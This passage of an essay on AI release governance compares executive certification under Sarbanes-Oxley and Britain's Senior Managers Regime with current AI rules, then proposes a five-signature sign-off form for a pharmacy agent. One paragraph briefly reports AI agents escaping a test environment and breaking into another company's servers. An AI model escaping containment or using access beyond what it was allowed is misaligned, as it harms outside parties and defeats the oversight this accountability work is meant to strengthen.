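The Act has no separate defence for executives who took reasonable steps. Limiting the certificate to what the executive knows has a similar effect, because an executive who evaluated the controls honestly and was deceived has not knowingly certified anything false. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification was wilful, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

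Prosecutors have rarely won such cases. The first chief executive they tried for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. The Act has been more effective at recovering money. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can make the two top officers return bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the misconduct wasn't theirs. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the commission had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud. This is close to what Kiener recommends, though Kiener's approver would owe an explanation rather than money.

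The best-known evidence on conduct is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting judgements but more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives seem to have become more careful about what they certified and shifted the manipulation to decisions the certificate didn't cover. The Act also introduced tougher audits and came just after famous scandals, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the signatures.

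An AI company might respond in the same way. If approvers had to vouch for test scores, staff could choose easier tests and still report the scores accurately.

### Bankers with written responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the firm gives the regulators a written statement of that manager's responsibilities. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards had complained that top bankers escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

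If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that the manager failed to take them.

TSB's 2018 computer migration closely resembles an AI approval. In April that year, the bank moved about five million customers to a new system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB later paid £48.65 million in fines and about £33 million in compensation. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators, also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB got adequate assurance that its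 main IT supplier, a sister company, was ready to run the system.

Abarca's duty was to make sure the bank had a sound basis for believing the supplier. He had not built the system, and nobody expected him to inspect its code. An approver who accepts a report of 2,000 passes is in much the same position.

In about ten years, the regulators have fined only a handful of senior managers for breaches of the regime. They can reply that its main purpose is to change behaviour before there is anything to punish. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the regime applied to all banks at once, which left no comparison group. In a 2019 review, the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, found that many firms couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct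 rules would look like in their own business.

Personal responsibility has proved workable in both systems, and a large organisation can still find people willing to take the jobs, but it has not been shown to prevent disasters in either.

### What AI companies have to do now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British approach. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The code suggests assigning these to, for example, a board committee, the heads of research or product, a chief risk officer and the head of internal audit, but it does not require any of them to certify a particular body of evidence.

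California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its duties on companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A court might have to decide whether repeating a figure that only an AI tool has checked is reasonable. But under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a false statement about the pharmacy agent would probably fall outside this rule.

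New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it would not have made those staff vouch for the results. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can test whether a company's claims have a sound basis, but an annual audit may come months after a release.

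Anthropic's policy is more specific about people than these laws are. It requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, with the board and the Trust joining them in some cases. But it doesn't require either officer to state which evidence came from AI tools or who checked it.

None of these rules appears to require a named person to vouch for evidence that an AI tool produced. New York could easily add such a requirement. Its Department of Financial Services, which will house the office that oversees the RAISE Act, already requires the firms it regulates to file a yearly cybersecurity statement signed by the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security. The signers can either certify that the firm complied or acknowledge that it didn't and describe what needs fixing, which makes the statement much more informative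 than one that only let them certify compliance.

### Objections and the power to delay

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice president signed and faxed it instead. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

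McDonald could refuse to sign, but he couldn't stop the launch, and his refusal never reached the people who could. A company that wants dissent to matter has to pass on each objection with the evidence, in the objector's own words, and make sure the objection still stands if someone else signs. The objector also needs the power to hold up the release long enough to check the doubt. The hold should have a time limit, because delay can also cause deaths.

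People will use these powers only if it is safe. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic promises to investigate reports that it has broken its safety policy, protect those who make them from retaliation, and update the board on them every quarter. Non-disparagement clauses in its agreements with current and former employees must not stop them from raising safety concerns. In February the company also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which seems useful because people often have doubts before they are ready to accuse anyone.

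A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such promises. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

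The three fired researchers disagree with OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job, and that he received no further details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. Huo (2026) reports the same basic conflict in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

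OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish a leak, but it can also call information "sensitive" because it is embarrassing. Colleagues who can't tell which happened may become more cautious. A company could reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what safety staff may tell an outside evaluator. It could also require a director outside the management chain to review any dismissal of someone who has recorded a safety objection.

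In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter. He was the first senior manager they fined under the Senior Managers Regime.

### How signatures go wrong

Naming one person may also give a company a scapegoat. Abarca appears to be the only individual the regulators fined over the TSB failure, although the bank's board had also approved the move. At an AI company, the named person could become another moral crumple zone, especially if the job has a grand title but little power. The best protection is to also name the people who control schedules and budgets, including, in the pharmacy case, whoever set the engineer's deadline.

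Personal responsibility also encourages people to produce paperwork that protects them. Before certifying the accounts, many American executives ask their subordinates to sign certificates of their own. This can reveal problems, but it can also shift the blame to people who have no power to refuse. Lawyers may tell staff to avoid putting doubts in writing, because a written doubt is evidence that someone knew. The rules have to reverse that incentive, so that an engineer who writes "I do not understand how this code treats missing recordings" is safer than one who says nothing, and her manager is in a worse position if he ignores her.

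The most likely failure is that people sign without understanding. Under the old Nimrod procedure, an adviser signed off work without having read the reports, and a busy approver with 30 statements to sign may do the same. There is no reason to think that signing makes people more careful. A famous 2012 paper reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top than at the bottom, but larger experiments in 2020 did not find this effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of evidence that some of the data were fabricated. A short form that requires facts, such as the number of recordings, is therefore better than a solemn declaration, because the approver has to get those facts from somewhere.

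### A sign-off for the pharmacy agent

The pharmacy company could adopt a form with five signatures. Each signatory would vouch for something different, so none of them could assume that another had covered their part.

| Who signs | What they state | On what checks | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | That an AI tool wrote the scoring code, and which parts of it she doesn't understand | Runs the code on missing, damaged and duplicated recordings | Can mark the evidence as incomplete, and nobody else can delete the note |
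| Checker from outside the test team | How many of the 2,000 trials have a complete recording, and what a sample of them shows | Counts every recording and watches 100 chosen at random | Can hold the release until someone explains every mismatch |
| Head of review | What the reviewers compared, what nobody examined, and which checks used the same data | Traces each main figure back to the raw records | Can hold the release for five working days and send an objection to the approver unedited |
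| Manager who sets the schedule | How many days the team asked for and how many it got | Compares both with the time that earlier tests took | Can postpone the release, and must give written reasons for refusing more time |
| Approver | How the evidence is most likely to be wrong, and why releasing the agent is justified anyway | Reads the other statements and every objection, and questions the checker in person | Can refuse or delay the release |

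*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that some group procedures can avoid both gaps and fragmentation only by having a single decider, so the approver alone makes the final decision. If the board wants to overrule a refusal, the directors who vote for release must sign the approver's statement themselves, and they then owe the families the explanation. The board therefore cannot quietly find someone more willing to sign, as McDonald's employer could.

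The AI reviewer does not sign anything, but if the head of review relies on its opinion, the statement must list the files it could read. In the original case, that list would not have included the recordings.

The checks do not take very long. Watching 100 trials at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, but that is more than two working days and would not have fitted into the engineer's original deadline. The schedule manager would have had to allow more time or explain in writing why not.

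With this form, the checker in the running example would have written "1,942" where everyone expected "2,000", and the release would have stopped until someone explained the other 58. If the checker had instead written "2,000" without counting, investigators would later have a false statement with a name and a date, and the approver would have a good excuse for believing it, provided there was no sign of trouble. If every statement was true and the agent still killed someone, the form would give a blameless approver most of what they needed to tell the families.

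The form would not catch everything. A simulated pharmacy can be unrealistic even when all 2,000 recordings are intact, and staff who know which figures they must certify may put less effort into the rest. The director responsible for the procedure should therefore revise the questions after each failure and near miss, and include the form in the planted-fault exercises. For example, someone could delete a few recordings and see whether the checker still writes "2,000". If so, the checker's signature is not evidence that the recordings are complete.
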